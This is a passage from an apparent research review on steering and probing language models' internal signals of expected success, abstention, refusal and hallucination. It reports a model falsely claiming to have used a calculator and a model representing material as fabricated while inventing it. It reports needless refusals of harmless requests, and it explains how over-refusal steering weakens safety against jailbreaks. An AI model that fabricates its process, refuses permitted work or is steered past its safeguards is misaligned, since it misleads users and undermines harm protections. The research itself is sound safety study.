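Familiarity is even less useful for tasks beyond the model's ability. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, it answered with a number rather than declining, and claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. They found no sign of a real calculation, although their method could have missed one. "Cosine" is a familiar word, so a check for unfamiliar terms would not have given a warning.

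### Known and unknown names in open models

Lindsey and colleagues built on an earlier result from open models. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they left out the rest.

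They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands. For each feature, they calculated the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did. A feature active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8. They looked for features that scored well on all four types of name, to exclude features tied to one subject, such as basketball.

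The best features were in the middle layers, and they reacted to small changes in a name. One was active on LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on unknown names, such as Wilson Brown, an invented player, "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Misspelling Michael Jordan as "Michael Joordan" was enough to activate this second feature.

Steering with these features changed how often the chat version of the smaller Gemma model abstained. On 100 questions about unknown names, turning up the unknown-name feature made the model abstain almost every time. Editing the model's weights so that it could not write along that feature's direction made abstentions much rarer. Turning up the known-name feature reduced abstentions only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. Random features served as a comparison. The steering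 was strong, at around twice the typical length of an activation. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the pretrained model, so post-training seems to have connected an existing signal for unfamiliar names to the new behavior of abstaining. Reasoning training similarly appears to have reused an existing direction for backtracking.

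The features also affect recall. To answer a question about a person, later layers fetch facts from the position of that person's name. Turning up the unknown-name feature made the parts of the model that fetch these facts draw less on that position, even when the name was well known. A steered model might therefore abstain both because it has less access to the fact and because it has become more cautious.

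A separate feature came closer to predicting, before the model answered, whether it would be correct. Ferrando and colleagues took questions that a small Gemma chat model had tried to answer and read its activations just before the answer began. One feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases about missing information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". The test excluded abstentions, so the model had given every wrong answer despite any warning sign in the feature's activity.

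### When the passage does not contain the answer

A question can also be unanswerable because the passage supplied with it doesn't contain the answer. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) gave Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B a passage and a question that the passage might or might not answer. For example, one passage says that Norman architecture came before Early Gothic, but the question is what came after Early Gothic. They tested the models on the datasets SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA, Natural Questions and MuSiQue.

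For each dataset, the researchers subtracted the model's average activation on answerable questions from its average on unanswerable ones. They did this at every layer and at several token positions just before the reply, which gave many candidate directions. They kept the direction that, when added to the activations, most increased the probability of the first token of "unanswerable", the word the prompt told the model to use if the passage lacked the answer.

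Projections along the chosen direction separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well. F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms in a score out of 100, ranged from 76 to 96 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. On unfamiliar datasets, the share of unanswerable questions detected using the direction fell by 7 points on average, compared with 30 points for a trained classifier. Most of the direction's loss came from the cut-off between "answerable" and "unanswerable", which needed resetting for each dataset.

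Steering had a large effect, but it wasn't selective. These are the average abstention rates over both models and all four datasets:

| Steering | Unanswerable questions | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly towards "unanswerable" | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Strongly away from "unanswerable" | 19.4% | 2.0% |

Without steering, the same prompt led the models to abstain on about 64% of unanswerable test questions. Strong steering one way made them decline almost all questions, including those whose answers were in the passage. Strong steering the other way made them answer four-fifths of the questions that had no answer in the passage. The direction clearly affects abstention, but this is less surprising than it seems because Lavi and colleagues selected it for its ability to make the model write "unanswerable".

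The direction also measures whether the passage supports an answer, which is not quite the same as whether the model expects to fail. For example, one question asks when the NBA, the American basketball league, added the three-point line, but the passage is about a soccer league. The correct label is "unanswerable", although a model may well have learned the date (1979) in training. The direction predicts success only because this task requires the answer to come from the passage.

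After the cut-off was reset, directions learned from passages also worked on SelfAware, a dataset that includes subjective and philosophical questions and questions on which scientists disagree. Their F1 scores were 71 to 79 there, but only 59 to 62 on questions with false assumptions, like the one about the king of France. A single direction may therefore cover several kinds of unanswerable question, but probably not all of them.

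### Detecting an unanswerable question but answering it anyway

In a 2026 forum study, a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B's activations just before the reply distinguished answerable from unanswerable SelfAware questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind). But the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

The model also declined 641 of 2,337 answerable questions (27%), a slightly higher rate than for unanswerable ones. Some of those abstentions were probably sensible, because a trivia question can have an answer that the model lacks. But the unanswerable questions that the model attempted also lay further towards the "unanswerable" end of the direction, on average, than those it declined (−1.82 against −1.47, with a spread of more than 1 in each group). If the signal controlled abstention, the declined questions should have been further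 towards that end.

The probe may partly recognise the style of each source, because SelfAware's answerable questions came from existing trivia collections and its unanswerable ones were assembled separately. Lavi and colleagues obtained lower scores on the same dataset with directions learned elsewhere, which would fit this explanation, although they used other models and a different measure. The probe's result therefore does not establish that the model had a clear internal warning and ignored it.

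Abstention is also not always the right response to a question without an agreed answer. If a user asks about the meaning of life, a model can describe several views without making anything up. The forum study, however, counted every attempt to answer an unanswerable question as a hallucination. It also used a small language model to identify abstentions, and the researchers checked only 15 of its classifications by hand.

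The passage experiments give a better-controlled estimate of the gap, because each dataset mixes answerable and unanswerable questions of a similar kind. On SQuAD, the direction identified 80% of unanswerable questions. Llama 3 abstained on 30% of them with an ordinary prompt and on 57% when the prompt told it to abstain if necessary, so clearer instructions closed part of the gap. The direction also raised more false alarms, so its advantage is smaller than the remaining gap suggests. Its F1 score was 83, compared with 76 for the model's own replies.

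A gap still remains, and it was larger on some other datasets. On RepLiQA, whose passages come from documents that are not on the web, the direction had an F1 score of 96 and the model's replies had 68. So a model sometimes contains information that could support better abstention but has little influence on what the model writes.

### Is a refusal an expected failure?

Models appear to refuse disallowed requests through a different mechanism. When Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude's refusal to write the bleach advertisement, they found that features for particular dangers fed into more general features for harmful requests, which then triggered the refusal. They did not find the "can't answer" circuit at work. Claude would advertise either product alone, so it was responding to the combination. They suggest that models learn about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that post-training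 connects these to a general tendency to refuse.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this division. It reports that the directions for different kinds of refusal form two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that are too vague or beyond the model's capability. But steering along directions from either cluster made models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The safety directions took effect at lower strengths, while at high strength all the directions behaved almost identically. Different reasons for declining may therefore lead to a shared final step, at which strong steering in almost any direction produces a refusal.

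This weakens the inference from steering, because if the functional welfare axis can act on that shared step, steering along it could cause refusals even if expecting failure rarely causes them in normal use. The claim that refusal is expected failure needs to pass several tests, most of which researchers have not yet tried.

If the claim is right, the signal should be lower before a refusal than before a compliant answer on the same topic. Jiang and colleagues found low readings on the value axis for politically sensitive prompts, but also for a harmless request about *Swan Lake*, and they did not compare matched topics. Researchers could do so by extending the bleach example, requesting advertisements for bleach, for ammonia, and for the two together. All three are about equally easy to write. A low reading for only the mixture would suggest that the signal includes expected disapproval.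 Similar readings for all three would suggest that the signal reflects the model's ability to do the task, and that something else causes the refusal.

Raising the signal should also reduce refusals. This is the only prediction with direct support, which comes from the welfare-axis results in *How's it going?* and covers only harmless requests. Another test would be to steer along the value axis on the political prompts that gave low readings. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports that steering with a different kind of direction removed a Qwen model's refusals on politically sensitive topics, while the model stayed safe on a standard set of harmful requests. So political refusals can change separately from safety refusals, but this result does not show that low expected success causes political refusals.

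A stricter test would remove the signal by holding it at a neutral level. If a low expectation of success is what makes a model refuse, refusals should then disappear or become much rarer. No such experiment seems to have been published for the value axis or the functional welfare axis, and the closest results concern other directions. Removing the unknown-name direction made abstentions much rarer in Gemma, as described above. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), weakening a direction that separates refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. If removing the welfare axis had a much smaller effect, that would suggest that expected failure influences safety refusals but isn't their main cause.

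The same work found that needless refusals look different from warranted ones inside the model. Along the direction for harmful requests, the harmless requests that the model refused lay among those it answered. Mistaking them for harmful requests therefore does not explain these refusals well, at least at the layer examined. An expectation of failure could more plausibly explain needless refusals than warranted ones.

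If every refusal is an expected failure, raising the signal should weaken warranted refusals along with needless ones, but if expected failure explains only the needless ones, warranted refusals should survive. Researchers could test this by steering a model along the welfare axis while giving it clearly harmful requests, but the published results do not appear to include such an experiment.

### Does curing needless refusals weaken needed ones?

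Experiments with other directions show why that test matters. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used five steering methods to reduce over-refusal in four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how often the models answered harmless requests that look harmful, and how safe the models' replies to harmful requests were. They then added *jailbreaks*, text designed to get around a model's safeguards, to the harmful requests and measured safety again.

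The table shows results before and after steering with the simplest method, which uses a difference of averages. The safety score runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a separate model trained to detect harmful content.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
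| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Steering made needless refusals much less common, halving them in Llama 3.1 8B. With plainly worded harmful requests, the safety score changed little in three of the models and fell by 0.08 in Llama 3.2 3B. Scores on tests of general knowledge and maths did not change significantly. With jailbreaks, however, the safety score fell in every model, a drop that a developer could miss by running only the other tests.

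Goyal and Daumé looked for an explanation in the Qwen model's activations. Harmful requests with jailbreaks lay much closer to harmless requests than plainly worded harmful ones did, which is consistent with the idea that jailbreaks make a request look harmless. Steering that makes a model more willing to answer requests in the region near harmless ones will also make it more willing to answer harmful requests with jailbreaks.

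They also tried a method designed to preserve warranted refusals. It largely worked for plainly worded requests, where safety changed by between −0.03 and +0.05, but with jailbreaks safety still fell by 0.09 to 0.25, so a carelessly chosen direction is not the only cause of the problem. If a disguised harmful request and an innocent one are represented almost identically inside the model, a fixed push can hardly affect one without affecting the other.

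All four models are small and date from 2024, and three were already fairly easy to jailbreak before any steering. Newer models may distinguish disguised harmful requests from innocent ones more clearly. The result also concerns directions built to reduce over-refusal, not directions for expectation of success. Raising the welfare axis might avoid the problem if it only removed misplaced doubt about harmless tasks. It might also worsen the problem, because a model that expects to do well has no obvious reason to examine a seemingly innocent request more closely. Steering along the axis with innocent, plainly harmful and disguised harmful requests could test which effect occurs.

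## Overconfident answers: whether steering corrects errors or only changes how often a model answers

Goyal and Daumé's steering removed needless refusals but also weakened some necessary ones. Steering against overconfident answers can similarly remove right answers along with wrong ones. Hallucinations may fall because the model has a higher threshold for answering, distinguishes better between right and wrong answers, or words the same false claims more cautiously, but none of these changes corrects a wrong answer.

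### One hundred questions

Suppose a model faces 100 questions and an internal signal is high for 50 of them. If it answers those 50, it gets 45 right and 5 wrong. If it answers the other 50, where the signal is low, it gets 15 right and 35 wrong. Answering everything gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. The table shows how different changes would affect these totals.

| Change | Right | Wrong and confident | Wrong but hedged | Abstained |
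|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the model answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Higher threshold | 45 | 5 | 0 | 50 |
| Higher threshold and better discrimination | 49 | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| More cautious wording | 60 | 5 | 35 | 0 |
| Repair of 10 errors | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

With the higher threshold, the model answers only when the signal is high. It avoids 35 errors but loses 15 correct answers. The signal is no better than before (the AUROC is 0.81 in both cases, counting ties as half). The model would get 30% of the low-signal questions right, so by the scoring rule in the first section, abstaining on them raises the score only if a wrong answer loses more than 3/7 of a point.

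With better discrimination, the high group contains 49 questions the model would get right and one it would get wrong, which raises the AUROC to 0.90. The model still answers 50 questions, so the extra correct answers cannot come from answering more often.

With more cautious wording, the model answers every question but puts "possibly" before any answer whose signal is low. Confident errors fall from 40 to 5, as they do with the higher threshold, but the reader still receives 40 false claims. The warning may help a reader who checks doubtful answers. The number of confident errors alone does not distinguish hedging from abstention, so a study also needs to report right answers, hedged errors and abstentions.

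### Why an equal push moves only the cutoff

Let *s*ᵢ be the projection of question *i* along a direction, and suppose the model answers when *s*ᵢ is above a cutoff *c*. Steering by α along the unit-length direction adds α to every projection, so the model now answers when

*s*ᵢ + α > *c*, which is the same as *s*ᵢ > *c* − α.

Adding α to every score keeps the difference between any two scores the same, because (*s*ᵢ + α) − (*s*ⱼ + α) = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ. The order of the questions therefore cannot change, and neither can the AUROC. Steering by −0.2 has the same effect as raising the cutoff by 0.2, as with the six scores in the first section.

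This argument holds at the layer where the researcher adds the vector, but later layers may respond unequally. For example, many models rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer uses it. In a toy model, each activation is a pair of numbers, and the direction is the first number. The activations (4, 3) and (0, 1), rescaled to length one, have first numbers of 0.8 and 0. Adding 4 to each original first number gives (8, 3) and (4, 1), whose first numbers rescale to 0.94 and 0.97, so the order reverses. Such a reversal could improve or worsen discrimination, since the calculation does not favour right answers.

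A researcher can also change the order deliberately by using a different push for each question. This helps if the size of the push depends on further information about whether the answer is right.

### Making doubtful answers sound doubtful

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that steers a model differently for each question. The method compares two kinds of uncertainty. One is *verbal uncertainty*, the doubt that an answer's wording conveys. For example, a model asked for England's 29th largest city conveys more verbal uncertainty if it replies "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" than if it replies "Bournemouth". A larger language model scored the verbal uncertainty of each answer.

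*Semantic uncertainty* is how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. Ji and colleagues grouped answers with the same meaning and calculated the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, while an even split between two meanings gives 0.69.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the two kinds of uncertainty correlated at 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on a set of questions from web searches (NQ-Open) and only 0.05 on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. So the model's wording was often a poor guide to how consistent its answers were.

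Ji and colleagues computed a direction for verbal uncertainty from activations at the last token of each question. They subtracted the average for questions with confidently worded answers from the average for questions with doubtfully worded answers. Adding this direction made answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. The direction learned from TriviaQA also worked on the other two datasets.

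They then steered answers that a detector had flagged as likely hallucinations. The strength of the push was the semantic uncertainty minus the verbal uncertainty, with both on a common scale. A question scoring 0.8 and 0.1 would get a push of 0.7, up to a set maximum, while one scoring 0.2 and 0.3 would get none. The averages over the three question sets were:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Wrong and confident | Abstained |
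|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.5% → 46.4% | 32.4% → 25.7% | 32.4% → 22.3% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.3% → 43.4% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 46.9% → 29.1% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.7% → 34.9% | 48.1% → 43.1% | 48.1% → 34.6% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.1% → 62.9% | 29.7% → 27.0% | 29.7% → 23.5% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

Ji and colleagues report that confident hallucinations fell by about 30%, averaged over the models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the fall was 10.1 percentage points. About a third of it (3.4 points) came from answers that were still wrong but now hedged. The other 6.7 points match the rise in abstentions, once the 2.1-point fall in right answers is subtracted from that rise. In Qwen, hedging accounts for more than half of the improvement. The share of right answers fell in every model, so steering raised the threshold for answering and made the wording more cautious,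 with no sign that it corrected errors. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not necessarily correct hallucinated answers.

The trade may still be worthwhile, since Llama 3.1 8B gave up roughly one right answer for every three wrong ones it avoided. That raises the total score if a wrong answer loses more than about a third of what a right answer gains. But the method relies on repeated sampling to identify which answers to doubt. When Ji and colleagues instead used probes to predict both uncertainties from the question alone, the results were weaker. On TriviaQA, the probes reduced confident errors only from 23.3% to 22.3%, while the full method reduced them to 19.0%.

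Random vectors of matching strength also reduced confident errors on TriviaQA, to 20.1%, so most of the improvement there apparently came from disturbing the flagged answers in any direction. The verbal-uncertainty direction mattered more on NQ-Open, where it lowered confident errors from 40.2% to 26.2%, compared with 35.2% for random vectors.

Adding verbal uncertainty to semantic uncertainty made the detector slightly better at identifying Llama 3.1 8B's hallucinations, raising AUROC from 0.79 to 0.80 on TriviaQA and from 0.71 to 0.76 on PopQA. Han and colleagues' confidence steering on SimpleQA-Verified offers no comparable evidence, since they measured only how the model rated answers it had already proposed.

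### Taking back a wrong answer

A model can also withdraw an answer after giving it. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied *retraction*, in which a model says, without being asked, that the answer it has just given is wrong. In one example, they asked for a politician born in New York City, placed the model's earlier answer, "Hillary Clinton", at the start of its reply, and let it continue. They included a wrong answer only if the model contradicted it when asked directly, for instance by correctly saying where Clinton was born.

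The models therefore had the knowledge to retract all of these wrong answers, but they seldom did. On questions about professions and birthplaces, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of them, and Qwen and Olmo models of similar size retracted 11% and 13%. Llama 3.1 70B retracted 53%.

To investigate why, Yang and Jia trained linear probes on right and wrong answers to other trivia questions, then applied them just after the model answered. They call the probes' reading the model's *belief*, meaning its internal assessment of the answer at that moment. Because the reading comes after the answer, it is not an in-advance correctness signal. It was much better at predicting whether the model would retract the answer than whether the answer was right. Three measures of uncertainty, including how much the model's answers varied across five attempts, predicted retraction barely better than chance.

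The models' activations just after a wrong answer often resembled those after a right one, even though the models could recall the contradicting fact when asked for it. This suggests that they did not usually detect an error and then leave it unreported. Anthropic found a different problem in Claude Mythos 5.1, whose activations sometimes represented material as fabricated while the model was making it up.

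Yang and Jia then steered the models at the last token of the answer, using the difference between average activations for right and wrong answers. Pushing towards "wrong" made retraction much more common, and pushing towards "right" almost eliminated it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the published results imply these counts for 601 wrong and 601 right answers:

| Change to the model | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
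|---|---|---|
| None | 155 (26%) | 17 (3%) |
| Steering towards "wrong" | 557 (93%) | 523 (87%) |
| Steering towards "right" | 4 (1%) | 0 (0%) |
| Adding the word "is" after the answer | 345 (57%) | 73 (12%) |
| Fine-tuning | 508 (85%) | 142 (24%) |

Steering towards "wrong" made the model retract nearly everything, as a large shift in the threshold would. Such retractions would be little help in deciding which answers to trust. On a second set of questions, which asked for a named parent's child, the steered model retracted right answers slightly more often than wrong ones (83% against 77%). Weaker steering might have done better. Yang and Jia chose the steering strength using ten wrong answers and no right ones, so they could not detect whether the model was retracting too many right answers.

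Adding the word "is" was far more selective on the birthplace questions. Without it, Llama stopped immediately after 74% of its answers, so it had no chance to retract them. When it had to continue, it often generated a fact that contradicted the answer. The extra word did not help on the questions about parents and children, where the retraction rate stayed at about 14%.

Yang and Jia fine-tuned the model to follow right answers with "is the correct answer" and wrong ones with "is not the correct answer". The fine-tuned model retracted most wrong answers and kept most right ones. The original belief probes, applied to its activations without retraining, also matched the facts more closely. Among these experiments, this is the best evidence that a model became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the training questions were of the same kind as the test questions.

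Part of the improvement may still come from the model retracting more readily. When Yang and Jia steered the fine-tuned model towards "right", it retracted 28% of wrong answers and 3% of right ones, almost the same rates as the original model without steering. Fine-tuning thus brought little benefit when retractions were this rare, although the steering may have distorted the comparison.

A small experiment on school maths problems tested whether steering could help a model correct an answer, not just retract it. Yang and Jia collected 188 wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4.1 mark the first mistake in each. In one problem, a download restarts from the beginning after reaching 40%, but the model calculated only the time for the remaining 60%. When the model was steered towards "wrong" around that mistake, its output stated that the whole file had to download again.

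With this steering, the model reached the right final answer in 38% of cases. Steering towards "right" also corrected 18%, although it should have made the model more committed to its mistake. Every original solution was wrong, so any disturbance could raise the score but not lower it. The difference of about 20 points is therefore a fairer estimate of the effect of the added doubt than the full 38%. The method also relied on another model to locate the mistake, and Yang and Jia did not test whether the same steering would damage correct solutions.

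### Errors that researchers can detect but not repair

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) points out that researchers usually report how well a direction detects errors separately from how well it corrects them, often using different models. Three other studies from 2026 tested both together.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, used a version of the numbers game from the television programme *Countdown*. One problem is to make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, which can be done with 10 × 50 − 75. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters to write out its search, including where it abandons an attempt and returns to an earlier state. The model solved 71% of test problems.

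At the end of a written solution, linear probes predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of about 0.94, but by then they were partly detecting whether nearly complete work was correct. They were less accurate earlier, though still better than chance. Nwadike and colleagues also labelled each intermediate state by whether the target could still be reached. Their example of a dead end is wrong, because after 6 × 75 = 450 the player can still reach the target with 450 − 50 ÷ (3 − 10 ÷ 10) = 425. If the labels contain similar mistakes, the results for intermediate states are less reliable, but those for final answers are unaffected.

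They built steering vectors from probe weights, from differences of averages, and by optimising a vector to make the correct final expression more probable. They first steered the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Steering corrected at most 5 of 256 answers. The difference of averages corrected 5 but spoiled 4, the optimised vector corrected 5 but spoiled 3, and steering all 22 heads with probe weights corrected 3 but spoiled 7. At the model's usual accuracy, about 74 of the 256 answers would have been wrong without steering, so many more could have been corrected. Steering more often during a solution changed more answers but mostly made them worse.

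This experiment tests whether steering corrects errors more cleanly than the earlier ones because it counts only complete answers that change from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The model is tiny and was built for a single game, so larger models might respond differently. But its small size allowed a much broader search for a useful steering direction than would be practical in a large model.

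Steering didn't repair code either in *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), which studied diffusion language models. These models start with a sequence of blanks and fill it in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. A warning signal could be especially useful here, since parts of the program can still change when it appears.

In six diffusion models, probes distinguished working from failing attempts at the same problem, with peak AUROCs between about 0.68 and 0.82. Because the attempts were at the same problem, difficulty can't explain the result. In one of the models, DiffuCoder, the probe also distinguished programs that differed by a single small edit, such as "<" changed to "<=", with an AUROC of about 0.67 to 0.69. However, DiffuCoder's own token probabilities predicted whether its programs would work almost as well as the probe did.

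DiffuCoder passed the tests on 43.3% of attempts without steering and 42.9% when steered with random vectors. Steering it towards working code lowered the rate to 38.8%, and steering it towards failing code lowered it to 29.8%. In a follow-up on 30 tasks, the model solved 15 without steering, 14 when steered towards working code and 5 when steered towards failing code. Restricting the steering to positions that were still blank brought the number solved back to 15. The model also solved only 5 tasks when steered with a vector optimised to make a reference solution more probable.

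The direction affects the code, because pushing it downwards does more damage than random vectors do, but this doesn't show that pushing it upwards can help. Adding random noise to the activations made the probe less accurate while the model's pass rate stayed fairly stable, which suggests that the model doesn't need a clean version of this signal to write working code.

The highest detection score comes from a medical study. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Linear probes distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98, but the model flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) in its replies.

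Basu and colleagues overstate the result when they describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. An AUROC of 0.98 measures ranking across all cutoffs, while 45% is the detection rate at one cutoff, so the difference between them has no clear meaning. Their keyword search also missed some warnings in the model's replies, and a refined version raised the detection rate to 73%.

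The probe's task may also have been easier than its AUROC suggests. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that detected only whether a physician or a patient wrote each case would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe's high AUROC is therefore weaker evidence of medical knowledge.

The most successful steering method tested added the difference between average activations for detected and missed hazards. At the highest strength, the model flagged 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed and stopped flagging 4 of the 65 it had caught. At a lower strength, it gained 5 detections and lost 5, while steering with a random vector led to 7 gained and 7 lost. Changing hazard-related features found by a sparse autoencoder had no effect on any case.

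In the best result, the model caught more hazardous cases, but the comparison between methods counts only those cases. It is therefore unclear whether the model became better at telling hazardous cases from harmless ones or just more willing to call any case urgent. Distinguishing the two requires the number of false alarms among harmless cases. The result is also only indirect evidence about expectation of success, because the probe measures whether a patient is in danger, not whether the model's answer will be right.

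### Why a signal may reveal an error without fixing it

A signal that an answer is wrong does not contain the right answer. If someone's birthday is equally likely to be any of 365 dates, identifying it takes about 8.5 bits of information (log₂ 365), but a right-or-wrong signal provides at most one. Ruling out 15 June still leaves 364 dates. Changing a model's expectation of success therefore cannot supply a fact the model lacks. At best, lowering the expectation makes the model abstain.

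A model may have everything it needs to correct an error in reasoning, but different errors need different corrections. Miglani and colleagues point out that a failing program may need a new boundary condition, a missing update or a different algorithm. Averaging over many failures can preserve what they have in common, which is enough to detect them, but cancel out the specific changes needed to fix them.

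A toy example with two numbers per activation shows how this can happen. Suppose correct answers have the activation (1, 0), one kind of error has (−1, 2), and another has (−1, −2). The first number separates correct answers from errors. If the two kinds of error are equally common, their average is (−1, 0), and subtracting it from the correct average gives the steering direction (2, 0). Adding this direction to the errors gives (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their first numbers now match that of correct answers, but their second numbers are still wrong because steering didn't change them.

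The signal may also result from a good solution rather than cause it. If later layers barely use the direction, changing it will have little effect on the answer. They might also undo the change by using other copies of the same information. Basu and colleagues suggest this explanation for why altering sparse-autoencoder features had no effect, but their experiments do not test it directly.

Steering could still correct some errors. In the download problem, greater doubt led the model to reread a condition in the question. Steering may therefore help when the model has the information it needs, the steering happens near the mistake, and the model can continue writing. Those conditions are much less likely to hold when the model guesses an obscure fact in a single word, or when a familiar name triggers an answer even though the model doesn't know the fact, as in the Karpathy example.

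### Unreliable vectors and side effects

A steering vector can work on average but have the opposite effect on some questions. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) examined this in Llama 2 7B, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and preferences, such as whether to take 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. For each question, Braun measured whether steering raised or lowered the model's preference for the intended answer.

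Two properties of the training activations predicted how reliable a steering vector would be. Each vector was the average of the differences between pairs of activations, one for each possible answer, and steering was more reliable when those differences pointed in similar directions. For example, the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with that average. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with it, so the average describes neither difference well. Steering was also more reliable when the activations for the two answers overlapped less along the vector.

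Braun did not study factual errors, but the results are direct evidence that the same steering can have different effects. They also fit the failures on code, where correcting different mistakes probably requires changes in different directions.

A vector that reduces hallucinations may also change other behaviour. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) applied five steering methods to small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and measured the effects on 17 datasets. They distinguished hallucinations that contradict material in the prompt from unsupported claims about the world. Steering barely reduced unsupported claims in Gemma and Qwen, but two of the methods improved Llama's score by about half its original value.

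The score was the percentage of prompts without a hallucination. If abstentions count as successes, as this description implies, some of the improvement may come from a higher threshold for answering. The score alone does not show whether the models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

To compare benefits with side effects, Siu and colleagues calculated the typical size of the changes on all the datasets they were not trying to affect:

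side effects = √(average of the squared changes).

If four unrelated scores changed by 0, 3, −4 and 0 points, the root-mean-square change would be √(25/4) = 2.5 points. Dividing the improvement in the target behaviour by this figure gives a ratio. For hallucination, the ratio exceeded 1 in only 2 of the 15 combinations of model and method. It was negative for four of the five methods in Gemma, meaning that those methods made hallucination worse on average.

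The side effects also varied between models. Steering the models away from contradicting the prompt made Gemma agree more often with left-leaning political statements and Llama with right-leaning ones. Scores on reasoning tests usually changed little, so a developer who checked only those would miss most of the side effects.

Siu and colleagues also tried applying a vector only when a prompt resembled those it was meant for. This generally improved the balance between benefits and side effects. But when they used it to stop Llama from contradicting its prompts, the model became more willing to comply with harmful requests, showed more explicit bias and did worse on questions about everyday morality.

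## Training answers to follow the expectation of success

Researchers have to reapply steering every time a model runs, and a fixed adjustment affects questions the model could have answered as well as those it could not. Training changes the model itself, with the aim that it answers when its expectation of success is high and abstains or hedges when it is low. Supporters describe this as making models more honest, which is different from making them more accurate or better calibrated.

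### Honesty, accuracy and calibration

*Honesty* here means that a model says what its internal state supports. If its activations indicate a 30% chance that its answer is right, an honest model abstains or gives the answer with a matching warning. According to *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals* (2024), an honest model also should not answer "I don't know" when it is certain. This definition requires only a reading from the activations, which a probe fitted on other questions can turn into a probability. It does not assume that the model has beliefs or can intend to deceive.

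A model that knows almost nothing, and says so, is honest but inaccurate.

A model can be calibrated without being honest. In the previous section's example of 100 questions, the model would get 45 of the 50 high-signal questions right and 15 of the 50 low-signal ones. Suppose it answers all 100 and gives 60% as its confidence each time. It is right 60 times, so its calibration is perfect, but its internal state supports 90% confidence on the high-signal questions and 30% on the low-signal ones.

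A model can also be honest and badly calibrated. Suppose it learned a set of birthdays from a website that got half of them wrong. Its activations look the same for the true and false dates and indicate 95% confidence, so it answers "95% sure" for each. Its stated confidence matches its activations, but only half of its answers are correct.

### CASAL: writing steering into the weights

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, trained part of one layer to reproduce the effect of steering. Their method has three steps:

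1. They ask the model each training question ten times. A question counts as known if at least seven answers are right and as unknown if at least seven are wrong. They drop the questions in between.
2. At one layer, they take the difference between the average activations for known and unknown questions, *v*. The target for a known question is its original activation plus α*v*, and the target for an unknown question is its original activation minus α*v*, where α sets the strength.
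3. They train one part of that layer to bring the activations close to their targets, then put the new weights into the model.

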